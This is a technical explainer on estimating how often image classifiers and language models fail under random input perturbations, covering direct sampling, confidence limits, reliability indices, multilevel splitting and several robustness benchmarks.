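# Estimating how often AI systems fail under random input changes, and smoothing pass/fail outcomes

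## Failure rates under random perturbation, and why pass/fail results are hard to average

The failure rate of an AI system under random perturbation is the probability that it gives a wrong answer when random noise disturbs an input it normally handles correctly. A network that reads handwritten digits may label a clean scan of a 3 correctly but read one in a thousand noisy copies as an 8. For a system that steers a car or an aircraft, engineers care about far smaller rates. Many of the methods for estimating these rates come from structural engineering, where people used the same mathematics to estimate the chance of structural failure decades before anyone applied it to neural networks.

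Much of the earlier work on neural networks tried to determine whether any input in a given region makes the network fail. Formal verification does this by producing either a proof that no such input exists or a counterexample. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) identified two drawbacks. A counterexample doesn't show whether failures are common or extremely rare, and proving that none exists took too much computation for the networks used in many applications. They proposed estimating the probability of failure instead, because most applications can tolerate some risk, so it is enough to show that the risk is below a threshold. A probability of zero corresponds to the verified case.

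### The score, the indicator and the rate

A failure rate depends on what counts as noise and what counts as failure. The tester defines the noise by choosing a perturbation distribution, the probability distribution of random changes to an input. For an image, the tester might draw uniformly from all images within some small distance of the original, or add independent Gaussian noise to every pixel. A failure rate means little without this distribution. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the example of a system that must detect people on railway tracks with a sensitivity of 99.9999%. That requirement allows at most one miss in a million in the environment where the operator expects the system to work. The same detector may have a quite different rate in thicker fog or on another line.

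The second choice is the score, a continuous number computed from the model's output that reaches zero or more exactly when the model fails. For an image classifier the usual score uses logits. A logit is the raw number that the network computes for each possible label, before a last step turns these numbers into probabilities; the label with the largest logit is the network's answer. Write z_i(x) for the logit of label i on input x, and c for the right label. The score is the best wrong logit minus the right one:

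s(x) = max over i ≠ c of z_i(x) − z_c(x)

Suppose that on a clean image of a 3, the logit for "3" is 9.1 and the logit for the runner-up, "8", is 6.4. The score is −2.7 and the network passes. If noise moves the two logits to 7.5 and 7.9, the score becomes +0.4 and the network fails. Other tasks need other scores. For a network that advises an unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions, Webb and colleagues use a score that reaches zero when the advice violates a stated safety property.

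The failure indicator throws away everything about the score except its sign. It equals 1 when s(x) ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. The failure rate p is its average over the perturbation distribution, and if q(x) is the probability density of the perturbed input x, that average is an integral:

p = ∫ 1[s(x) ≥ 0] q(x) dx

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of realistic size, because the failing inputs form a region with a complicated shape in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A tester can instead run the network on particular inputs and look at the results.

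### What direct sampling costs

The obvious method is direct sampling, also called naive Monte Carlo: draw N independent perturbations, run the model on each, and report the fraction that fail. On average this fraction equals p. How far a single estimate strays from p follows from a short calculation. The indicator takes only the values 0 and 1, so it equals its own square, and the average of its square is therefore also p. Its variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average, which is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging N independent results divides the variance by N:

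variance of the estimate = p(1 − p)/N

The variance shrinks as p shrinks, which makes the method look better for rare failures than it is. If the true rate is one in a million, an estimate of zero is off by only 0.000001, and it is useless. The sensible yardstick is the relative error, the standard error of the estimate (the square root of its variance) divided by the true value:

relative error = √((1 − p)/(pN))

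For small p, the relative error is close to 1/√(pN), where pN is the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about a hundred observed failures, however rare failures are. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives an equivalent rule of thumb, that estimating a rate near 10^−r with 10% error takes about 10^(r+2) samples.

This problem arises even with small networks. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, trained a classifier with two layers of 20 neurons each on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They added Gaussian noise to all 784 pixels of one correctly classified image, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 0.2. At the smaller noise levels, ten million direct samples produced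 no usable estimate.

### What zero failures can show

A run without failures still carries information, and the standard way to extract it is the Clopper–Pearson confidence limit, which dates from 1934. Suppose the tester sees k failures in N trials. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the largest rate at which k or fewer failures would still have at least a 5% chance of occurring. For k = 0 the calculation fits on one line. The chance that N independent trials all pass is (1 − p)^N, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives

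upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −2.996. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the rule and finds that a limit below 0.001 requires 2,995 trials without a failure. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, adds that 299 are enough for 0.01 and 29 for 0.10. Medical researchers have used the shortcut for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting a series of operations with no deaths or complications, but only for series of more than 30 patients.

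The guarantee is that, over many repetitions of the whole test, the limit falls below the true rate at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular p has a 95% chance of lying below 3/N. It also requires independent trials from the stated distribution and an N fixed in advance, so a tester who stops as soon as the results look good needs a different procedure.

A clean run, with no failures, may do little to separate a safe system from a less safe one. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared two hypotheses about a language model tested on 520 harmful prompts, with harm rates of 0.001 and 0.0005. A clean result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, which is very weak evidence. If the rates are 0.01 and 0.005, the same result is nearly 14 times as likely under the lower rate as under the higher one.

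Clopper–Pearson limits are also conservative. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that N trials have only N + 1 possible outcomes, so the limit can match its stated error rate exactly at no more than N + 1 values of p. At all other values, it is looser than necessary. Voráček studies randomized smoothing, which uses the same limits to compute a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input can alter the answer of a noise-averaged classifier. Randomized smoothing usually uses 100,000 noisy copies of each input and a permitted error of 0.1%.

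### A worked example: failure beyond three standard deviations

An example with a known answer makes it possible to check each method. Take an input with Gaussian noise on every coordinate, and let u be the noise vector measured in standard deviations, so that each coordinate of u is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Choose one direction, a vector w of length 1. The model fails when the noise along that direction reaches 3 standard deviations, so the score is

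s(u) = w·u − 3

where w·u is the component of the noise along w. A classifier with two labels whose logits are linear in the input has a failure region of just this shape.

Gaussian noise of equal strength in every coordinate has the same distribution in every direction, so w·u is a standard normal variable for any w and any number of dimensions. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. By symmetry, the variable is as likely to exceed 3 as to fall below −3, so p = Φ(−3), which is about 0.00135, or one failure in 741 trials.

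Direct sampling then needs about 74,000 trials, or (1 − p)/(0.01p), for a relative error of 10%. Roughly 100 of those trials fail, and the other 73,900 all return 0. A tester who stops at 1,000 trials has about a one-in-four chance of seeing no failures. In that case the Clopper–Pearson upper limit is 0.003, which is valid but more than twice the real rate.

The nearest failure point is the failing perturbation closest to the unperturbed input, with distance measured in noise standard deviations. In the example, it is the point 3w, reached by moving straight along w until the model fails. Its distance from the unperturbed input is the reliability index, β, which here equals 3. *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025) traces this definition to the engineers Hasofer and Lind in 1974. The density of Gaussian noise falls with distance from the unperturbed input,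 so the nearest failure point is also the most probable failing perturbation.

From β alone, engineers get a quick estimate of p. The first-order reliability method finds the nearest failure point, replaces the true failure boundary with a flat one that touches it there, and computes the probability beyond the flat boundary. As *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (2021) sets out, that probability is exactly Φ(−β), so the estimate is

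p ≈ Φ(−β)

In the example the boundary is flat to begin with, and the estimate is exact. It shows how steeply the cost of direct sampling climbs as failures move farther away:

| β | Failure rate Φ(−β) | Direct samples for 10% relative error | Clean trials for a 95% limit at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023 | 4,300 | 130 |
| 3 | 0.00135 | 74,000 | 2,200 |
| 4 | 0.000032 | 3.2 million | 95,000 |
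| 5 | 0.00000029 | 350 million | 10 million |
| 6 | 0.000000001 | 100 billion | 3 billion |

The estimate is less accurate when the boundary is curved. In one of the geotechnical cases, β was 2.74, which gives a failure rate of 0.00307, while ten million direct samples gave 0.00287. This 7% overestimate is harmless for most purposes, but the error can be much larger. Adding a second flat boundary to the example, 3 standard deviations away on the opposite side, doubles the true rate but leaves β at 3. The error is more extreme for a model that fails everywhere outside a ball of radius 3. Its β is also 3, but in 784 dimensions a typical noise vector is about 28 standard deviations long, so the model fails on practically every sample.

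The nearest failure point may also be hard to find. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) warns that the search relies on the score leading steadily toward that point, which may not happen on a complicated surface.

### What the jump in the indicator costs

The score in the example is perfectly smooth, but the indicator made from it jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary and is flat everywhere else. This jump causes three separate problems.

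One problem is that the estimate has high variance when failures are rare. A sample that barely passes and one that passes easily both count as 0, so the tester learns almost nothing from each passing sample, even though it takes a full run of the model. The scores of those 73,900 passing samples contain information about where the boundary lies, but averaging the indicator discards it.

The indicator also has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so an optimizer can't use that gradient to lower the failure rate. The failure rate does change smoothly with the model. In the example, moving the threshold from 3 to 3.1 standard deviations cuts p from 0.00135 to 0.00097. But a tiny shift in the threshold almost never changes the result on any given sample, so the derivative of each sample's result is 0, and the average of those derivatives is also 0.

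Smoothing the jump between pass and fail only partly helps when failures are rare. *Maximizing Reliability with Bayesian Optimization* (2026) presents a method for choosing reliable designs. The method averages over the uncertainty of a statistical model, which removes one of the pass/fail indicators, but the gradient still nearly vanishes when all the samples lie well below the failure threshold. For failure probabilities between 10^−6 and 10^−8, it therefore draws noise three times as wide and reweights the results.

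Finally, the jump between pass and fail reduces the benefit of quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which replaces random points with points spread evenly over the space. With random points, the error shrinks like N^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many samples. Evenly spread points can do much better on a well-behaved function, because its value at each point is close to its values nearby. *On the error rate of conditional quasi-Monte Carlo for discontinuous functions* (Zhijian He, 2017) gives the error for such a function in d dimensions as roughly N^(−1) times a power of log N. With a jump, the rate may be no better than about N^(−1/2 − 1/(4d − 2)). In two dimensions that is N^(−0.67), which still improves on random sampling. For a 784-pixel image the exponent is −0.5003, almost the same as for random sampling.

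Five approaches handle these difficulties differently. Counting does not reduce them; it reports the fraction of random perturbations that fail, with a confidence limit. Steering concentrates samples where failures occur, using either importance sampling, which draws from a distribution rich in failures and reweights the results, or adaptive splitting, which expresses a small probability as a product of larger ones. Preintegration integrates out one noise variable, exactly or numerically, so that each sample of the others yields a probability instead of a pass or fail. Approximating the indicator replaces its jump with a steep but smooth curve, which introduces some bias but provides a usable gradient. Extrapolation uses the scores of samples that passed to estimate how much probability lies beyond zero, where the tester may have seen no failures.

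## Counting failures directly, and choosing the perturbations to count over

Direct sampling is the slowest way to estimate a failure rate when failures are rare, but it has the fewest ways to go wrong. It needs only a pass or fail from each run, so a tester can use it on a commercial model that returns only its answers, and on tasks with no natural score, such as judging whether a chatbot's reply gives dangerous advice.

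Counting also assumes nothing about the shape of the failure region, so the curved boundaries that cause errors in the reliability index do not affect it. The formula for the relative error doesn't include the number of input dimensions, so a large photograph needs no more samples than a small one. The Clopper–Pearson limits hold for any model and any number of trials if the trials are independent. A tester who stores the outputs can later change the definition of failure and recount without rerunning the model.

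Testing takes longer when the failure rate to rule out is smaller. Suppose a network labels 10,000 images a second. Showing that its failure rate on one image is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure, or five minutes. Doing the same for each of 10,000 test images takes 35 days. For a rate of one in a billion, a single image takes three and a half days and the whole test set takes 95 years. Measuring the rate to within 10%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, takes about 33 times as long.

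Direct counting reaches its limit much sooner with language models. Each trial in one safety test used about 1,800 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), including those for a second model that judged the reply. With trials of that size, establishing an upper bound of one in a thousand on the failure rate for a single prompt takes 5.4 million tokens, and a bound of one in a million takes 5.4 billion.

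### Counting failures of image classifiers

Most published counts concern failure rates well above these extremes. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the first benchmark for this kind of robustness and covers 229 trained classifiers, seven image datasets and ten network designs. Its main test shifts every pixel by a random amount, drawn uniformly up to a set limit, and counts how often the network still classifies the image correctly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report the average over images and the share of images whose failure rate is below a threshold such as 1%.

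The benchmark compares ways of training a network. Standard training uses clean images, and noise training adds a random perturbation to each one. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) training draws several perturbations per image and concentrates on the most damaging. Adversarial training uses the network's gradients to search for a perturbation that causes an error, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD), and then trains on it. A hybrid called AT-PR runs several such searches and picks the error surrounded by the largest region of other errors.

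The table gives results for ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The last two columns show the clean accuracy multiplied by the pass rate, which is the share of all test images that the network labels correctly both with and without noise.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Failure rate, noise up to 0.03 | Failure rate, noise up to 0.12 | Right with and without noise, 0.03 | Right with and without noise, 0.12 |
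|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 2.4% | 52.9% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.9% | 29.5% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 1.3% | 31.7% | 88.7% | 61.4% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 0.3% | 4.5% | 86.1% | 82.4% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 0.4% | 5.2% | 83.5% | 79.5% |

Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training gives a lower failure rate under random noise than noise training does, although it isn't designed for random noise. This held even when they trained and tested the noise-trained networks on the same kind of noise, whether uniform, Gaussian or Laplace. They suggest that training methods designed for random noise may therefore have little practical use.

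The table only partly supports that suggestion. The benchmark's failure rates exclude images that the network mislabels without noise, because repeating a wrong answer under noise is not useful robustness. But users encounter both kinds of error, and counting both reverses the order at the smaller noise level. The standard network labels 92.6% of images correctly both with and without noise, compared with 83.5% for the adversarially trained one. At the larger noise level, adversarial training and AT-PR are well ahead on either measure.

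### Exact bounds over all inputs

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, use a measure that includes both kinds of error. This measure, "tower robustness", is the probability that the model answers correctly on a random perturbation of a random input, and they bound it in two stages.

On each image, they test whether the failure rate is below a threshold κ. The image passes if the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on its failure rate, at confidence 1 − α, is no higher than κ. Let A be the share of images that pass. The bound is then

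tower robustness > (1 − κ)(A − α)/(1 + α)

An image whose true failure rate exceeds κ passes by luck with probability at most α, so A cannot be far above the true share of good images. The model answers correctly on each good image at least 1 − κ of the time, and the bound counts all the others as always failing. The same premises justify a denominator of 1 − α, so the published bound is valid but looser than necessary.

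Better bounds require more samples. With κ and α both at 0.1, an image needs only 22 clean runs to pass, but the bound is only 0.736 even if every image passes. At 0.01, an image needs 459 clean runs and the bound can reach 0.970. At 0.001, it needs 6,905 and the bound can reach 0.997, but a test set of 10,000 images then requires at least 69 million runs.

On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255 (about 0.03), Mu and Lim obtained their highest lower bound, above 90.6%, for CVaR training. PGD training came second at slightly over 80%. In PRBench, PGD is ahead of CVaR. The treatment of clean errors explains much of this difference, since CVaR is also ahead of PGD in the fifth column of the table. But it does not explain why standard training beats CVaR in that column and not in Mu and Lim's results.

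"Exact" describes the test on each image, but the final bound treats the observed share A as the true share over all possible images. With 10,000 images the resulting error is small, because A has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points when it is near 95%.

A tester who wants only the overall average can more simply draw one random perturbation for each of 10,000 independently chosen images. This gives 10,000 independent trials of the same quantity that Mu and Lim bound. If 500 fail, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the overall error rate is about 5.4%. The two-stage method is worth the extra work when the tester also needs to know which images are fragile, or wants to combine counts with formal proofs that cover some of the images.

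### Rewordings and repeated runs of language models

Text has no obvious counterpart to Gaussian noise. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) instead alters prompts in ways that should not change the correct answer. It adds typos or extra spaces, pads the prompt with quotation marks or blank lines, inserts irrelevant material, such as a persona, or paraphrases the question. Human annotators and a language model checked samples of the altered prompts, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the information needed to answer.

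The most damaging word-level change lowered scores on six multiple-choice benchmarks by an average of 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Padding lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, by 21.6 points. Newer models have since replaced both commercial models. These figures also come from the worst change in each group, so they overstate the failure rate for a user making typical mistakes. The effect on comparisons may matter more, since a single type of change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

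Romanou and colleagues then ask how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording. Let a_i be the share of wordings for which the model answers question i correctly. The total variance of the right-or-wrong results splits into two parts:

total variance = variance of a_i across questions + average of a_i(1 − a_i)

A model that is right 80% of the time has a total variance of 0.16, whether it always answers the same 80% of questions correctly or answers every question correctly under 80% of the wordings. In the first case all the variance lies between questions, and in the second all of it lies within questions. The within-question share was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

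That share is an upper limit on the effect of wording, because the researchers ran each prompt only once. A model that samples its words at random may answer the same prompt differently, and with a single run we can't tell whether the sampling or a typo changed the answer.

Repeating the same prompt isolates the second kind of variation. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) sent safety-related prompts to language models many times and had a judge label each reply. The first phase used one small model, Gemma-3N-E4B-it. At temperature zero, where the model should always choose its most likely next token, about 5.5% of outputs failed. The failure rate rose to 6.8% at temperature 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), a shorter account of the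 same study, gives the same three figures, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

The 5.5% average does not by itself show that results vary from run to run, because a perfectly repeatable model would produce the same average if it always failed on 5.5% of the prompts and never on the rest. The second phase, which compared four models, provides better evidence of this variation. For each model, the share of prompts with no observed failure was lower after many repeats than after three. Some prompts fail only occasionally, and a test with three runs tends to miss them.

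The definition of failure matters at least as much as the number of runs. Broadwater collected 9,000 replies from each model at temperature zero, 100 for each of 90 prompts, and counted them in three ways:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Harmful replies, or no refusal where the model should refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| Either of these, or gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% |

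Gemma's failure rate is 11 times GPT-OSS's under the middle definition and only 2.5 times under the broadest.

A scoring program can also mark correct answers as failures. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, asked five small models to reason step by step before answering multiple-choice questions, but the scorer still read only the first character of each reply. Average accuracy appeared to fall from 80% to 14%. Rescoring the same replies by looking for the final answer recovered 94% of the loss. A Clopper–Pearson limit accounts only for sampling error, so it would have precisely bounded the rate of failures the scorer recorded rather than the rate of wrong answers.

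### Why variants of one prompt are not independent tests

A large number of runs can come from a small number of prompts. Suppose a tester takes m prompts at random and runs each n times. Let B be the variance of the failure rate between prompts and W the average variance between runs of the same prompt. The variance of the overall estimate is

B/m + W/(mn)

Running each prompt more times reduces only the error from variation within prompts. If 90 prompts are run 100 times each, the average failure rate is 5.5%, and half of the total variance is between prompts, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points. Treating the 9,000 results as independent would give 0.24 points, about a seventh of the correct value.

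Whether the runs count as independent depends on what the tester wants to estimate. If the tester cares only about those 90 prompts, repeated runs of each are independent trials, apart from any effects of shared servers. If the tester wants to predict failures on new prompts, the sampled unit is the prompt, and its 100 runs aren't independent because they share whatever makes that prompt easy or hard. Broadwater accounts for this when comparing temperatures by resampling whole prompts to compute the confidence intervals.

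Rewordings have the same problem. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) expanded 100 school mathematics problems into 4,473 tests, about 45 per problem. If half the variance in outcomes lay between problems, those tests would give about as much information about new problems as 200 independent tests. If none of the 4,473 tests failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.07% if the tests were independent, but 3% if all the variants of a problem passed or failed together.

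Statisticians usually deal with this by calculating clustered standard errors, which treat each original problem and its variants as one group. Miller recommended them for AI evaluations in a report for Anthropic. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviews that report and presents a method, described below, that handles related groups of tasks differently.

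### The choice of perturbation distribution

The main objection to counting is that the result depends on the chosen perturbation distribution, and more samples cannot correct a bad choice. A confidence limit calculated for one kind of noise does not apply to another. In Zhang and colleagues' results at the 0.12 noise level, the standard ResNet-18 fails on 53% of perturbations with uniform noise, 69% with Gaussian noise and 70% with Laplace noise. For the PGD-trained network, the three rates are 5%, 8% and 9%.

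Choosing the perturbations includes deciding how large they should be. In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues estimate the size instead of fixing it in advance. The tester sets the share of images that may be vulnerable, say 5%, and the method estimates the largest perturbation size that stays within that limit. Their measure concerns worst-case changes, but the same approach would work for a failure rate. It does not determine which perturbations of a given size are likely.

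Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, avoid committing to one distribution. They define a set P of admissible distributions, all confined to perturbations below a given size, and look for the least favorable member. Written as a failure rate, their objective is

p* = sup over q in P of ∫ 1[s(x) ≥ 0] q(x) dx

where "sup" means the smallest value that no member of P exceeds. The result depends heavily on what P contains. If it includes every distribution within the size limit, it includes those that put all their probability on a single perturbation. Then p* equals 1 whenever any failing perturbation exists, and the measure becomes the familiar worst-case test. To get anything in between, the tester has to restrict P.

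In practice, the method searches only mixtures of a few Gaussian distributions. A small neural network chooses the weights, centers and spreads of the mixture. The method draws a low-resolution perturbation from the mixture, enlarges it to the size of the image, and squeezes it to fit the limit. Because pass/fail results give no gradient, training minimizes a smooth function of the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest logit among the other classes. After training, the method draws new perturbations for test images and counts failures in the ordinary way. The search therefore needs access to the classifier's internals, although the final count does not.

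The researchers tried four versions, in which the mixture could depend on the image, on its correct label, on both or on neither. The table gives failure rates for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at three limits on the pixel change. The last row gives the share of images for which a PGD attack found a failing perturbation.

| Perturbations | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
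| Learned, same for every image | 2.5% | 8.9% | 26.8% |
| Learned, depends on the label | 4.4% | 13.5% | 35.1% |
| Learned, depends on the image | 1.3% | 5.0% | 15.8% |
| Learned, depends on both | 3.2% | 9.0% | 23.7% |
| PGD attack | 65.1% | 93.7% | 99.95% |

A learned distribution can raise the failure rate more than tenfold over uniform noise of the same maximum size, so the choice of uniform noise strongly affected the result. The table also shows that the search for image-dependent distributions did not find the best one. Wang and colleagues prove that the best image-dependent distribution must cause at least as many failures as the best single distribution for all images, since an image-dependent distribution can be the same for every image. But at 16/255, their image-dependent search reached only 15.8%, against 26.8% for the simpler version, so it fell at least 11 points short of the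 maximum.

Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. When they changed the network that supplies image features to the search, but kept the classifier under test and the size limit the same, the estimated failure rate fell from 23.7% to 13.6%. The researchers present their measure as conservative, and it is conservative as defined. But the search result shows only that some admissible distribution has a failure rate at least this high. Other admissible distributions could have higher rates.

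Even with a perfect search for the worst distribution, the tester would still have to decide which distributions to allow and whether the worst of them could plausibly occur. Sensor noise in a camera, for example, has physical causes and does not tend toward the patterns that confuse a particular classifier.

### Taking the distribution from real use

Software engineers have an older answer, which is to find out how people use the system. An operational profile is a probability distribution over inputs that represents how often each kind occurs in actual operation. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply the idea to language models. They divide tasks into domains, such as coding and reading, and divide each domain into narrower types. If θ_ij is the success rate on type j within domain i, the overall success rate is a weighted average:

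p_L = Σ_i W_i Σ_j Ω_ij θ_ij

W_i is the share of use in domain i, and Ω_ij is the share of that domain's use in type j. If the tasks are independent, the probability of completing the next n without a failure is p_L^n.

Their test results show how much the weights can matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average success rate of 47% on two sets of coding tasks and 87% on two sets of reading tasks. It would therefore fail about 45% of the time for users who spend 80% of their time on coding and 20% on reading, and about 21% of the time for users with the reverse split. The chance of ten successes in a row differs far more, at 0.3% for the first group and 9.5% for the second.

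The success rates are uncertain, especially for types of task with few test results. The model therefore assumes that the success rates of types in the same domain come from a common distribution. With plenty of data, the estimate for a type depends mostly on its own results; the less data it has, the more the estimate depends on other types in its domain, but never on types in other domains.

Such a model needs a prior, a description of what the assessor believed before seeing the data, and assessors may well disagree about it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues accept a range of priors and report the resulting range of conclusions. For example, if a system fails 3 of 10 trials and the prior counts as 1 to 3 earlier failures and 1 to 3 earlier passes, the estimated failure rate ranges from 0.29 to 0.43. With thousands of trials, the range would nearly disappear.

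An operational profile can base the perturbation distribution on real usage, but only if someone collects the usage data. The researchers had none for their main experiments, so they set the weights in proportion to the sizes of the benchmark datasets, a stand-in they say is unsuitable for real deployments. Their method can also treat the weights as uncertain, which widens the range of conclusions but doesn't show where the true weights lie. The method assumes that each task starts in a fresh session, so it doesn't cover agents that carry memory between tasks.

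Getting enough data is much harder when failures are rare. Suppose a vision system fails one time in ten in dense fog and almost never otherwise. If dense fog makes up 0.1% of its use, the overall failure rate is one in 10,000. If the true share is 0.001%, the rate is one in a million. To support a claim of one in a million, the operator has to estimate the frequency of conditions that occur once in 100,000 uses, which is itself a rare-event problem.

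## Steering samples toward failures

Direct sampling uses almost all of its computation on inputs that pass. If the failure threshold in the worked example moves from 3 to 4.75 standard deviations, the failure rate drops to one in a million, and the tester needs 100 million runs to see about 100 failures.

Splitting and importance sampling both get more information from each run, but both need more than pass/fail results. Splitting needs a score from every run, and importance sampling needs some idea of where the failures are.

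### Splitting a small probability into larger ones

Kahn and Harris published the idea of splitting in 1951, in a paper on estimating how many particles get through a barrier. Webb and colleagues adapted a later version, adaptive multilevel splitting, to neural networks. It places a series of levels L_1 < L_2 < … < L_K = 0 on the score. Any perturbation that reaches a score of zero has also reached every lower level, so the failure rate is a product of conditional probabilities:

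p = P(s ≥ L_1) × P(s ≥ L_2 | s ≥ L_1) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_(K−1))

Six factors of one tenth make one in a million, and 900 independent samples are enough to estimate a probability of one tenth to within 10%. The hard part is drawing samples that already satisfy each condition. The algorithm does this as follows:

1. Draw N perturbations from the original distribution, run the model on each and sort them by score.
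2. Set the next level at the score that the best fraction ρ of the samples reach, or at zero if that score is above zero. With N = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, the level is the 1,000th highest score. Multiply the running estimate of p by the fraction of samples at or above the level.
3. Discard the samples below the level, and draw N new ones from the survivors with replacement. Most of these are duplicates.
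4. Move each duplicate M times at random, without letting its score fall below the level.
5. Return to step 2 with the moved samples, and stop when the level reaches zero.

Step 4 uses the Metropolis–Hastings rule, a standard way to draw from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. Each move proposes a small random change to a sample. If the new score is below the level, the sample stays put. Otherwise it moves with probability min(1, q(x′)/q(x)), where q is the density of the perturbation distribution, x the old position and x′ the new one. For uniform noise this ratio is always 1 inside the permitted range, so the sample moves whenever the proposal is in range and not below the level. After enough moves, the duplicates have spread out over the region above the level in proportion to q. Webb and colleagues halve a sample's step size when its acceptance rate is below 23.4% and otherwise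 increase it by 2%.

If no input fails, the levels approach zero but never reach it. Webb and colleagues therefore choose a threshold P_min and report a failure rate of zero once the running estimate, which can only decrease, falls below it. In one experiment they set P_min to e^(−250), about 10^(−109).

In the worked example with the threshold at 4.75 and ρ = 0.1, the six levels fall where the noise along the failing direction is about 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75 standard deviations. The squared relative error of each factor is (1 − 0.1)/(0.1N) = 9/N, which is 0.0009 for N = 10,000. Squared relative errors approximately add when estimates are multiplied, so the squared relative error of the product is about 6 × 0.0009 = 0.0054, and its relative error is about √0.0054, or 7.3%.

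Each move takes another run of the model. With M = 1,000, the setting that Webb and colleagues used most, moving 10,000 samples after each of six levels takes 60 million runs, in addition to the 60,000 runs for the samples themselves. Direct sampling takes 185 million runs to reach the same error.

| Failure rate | Levels | Ideal relative error | Runs for splitting, M = 1,000 | Runs for direct sampling, same error |
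|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^(−4) | 4 | 6.0% | 40 million | 2.8 million |
| 10^(−6) | 6 | 7.3% | 60 million | 185 million |
| 10^(−9) | 9 | 9.0% | 90 million | 120 billion |
| 10^(−12) | 12 | 10.4% | 120 million | 93 trillion |

With these settings, splitting is a poor choice for a rate of one in 10,000, saves a factor of three at one in a million, and is the only practical option of the two at one in a trillion. The errors in the table are best cases, calculated on the assumption that the moves make the samples independent again. Duplicates that have not moved far enough still resemble each other, which increases the error and can bias the estimate.

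### Tests of splitting on neural networks

Webb and colleagues first tested splitting where they could check the answers, on a six-input network that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network is small enough that formal verification had already settled all 500 of its properties, showing that 172 have a counterexample and 328 do not. Splitting found a counterexample for each of the 172 and returned zero for the other 328. Direct sampling with ten billion draws also returned zero for the 328, but it found no counterexample for eight of the 172. Direct sampling took about three minutes per property, while splitting took about three seconds.

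The eight misses count against direct sampling only if the tester wants to know whether a counterexample exists. After ten billion runs without a failure, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the failure rate is 3 × 10^(−10), so a tester who needed to show a rate below one in a billion would have had the right answer for those eight too.

On the same properties, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.25 or 0.5 biased the estimates for rarer failures unless M was large, probably because the extra levels let errors from imperfect moves build up. In theory, a larger ρ also reduces the variance, because each level discards fewer samples. With ρ at 0.1, changing M from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

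Larger inputs need more moves. Webb and colleagues tested networks with two layers of 256 neurons on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, drawing uniform noise around ten test images from each set. On MNIST, 250 moves gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 images, which have about four times as many input values, needed more moves for comparable accuracy, and the tests used up to 2,000. Each estimate took a few minutes with splitting and twenty minutes with direct sampling, which used five billion draws.

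The largest test used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photograph, and a network with about two million parameters. Memory limited N to 300. Splitting took 5 to 15 minutes and matched direct sampling with five million draws, which took an hour. With so few samples, the ideal relative error at a failure rate of one in a million is 42%, which is small enough to distinguish a rate of 10^(−6) from 10^(−9) but too large to compare two similar networks. The two methods could be compared only at noise levels where direct sampling produced failures. For rarer failures, the evidence for splitting's estimates is that they stabilize as M increases.

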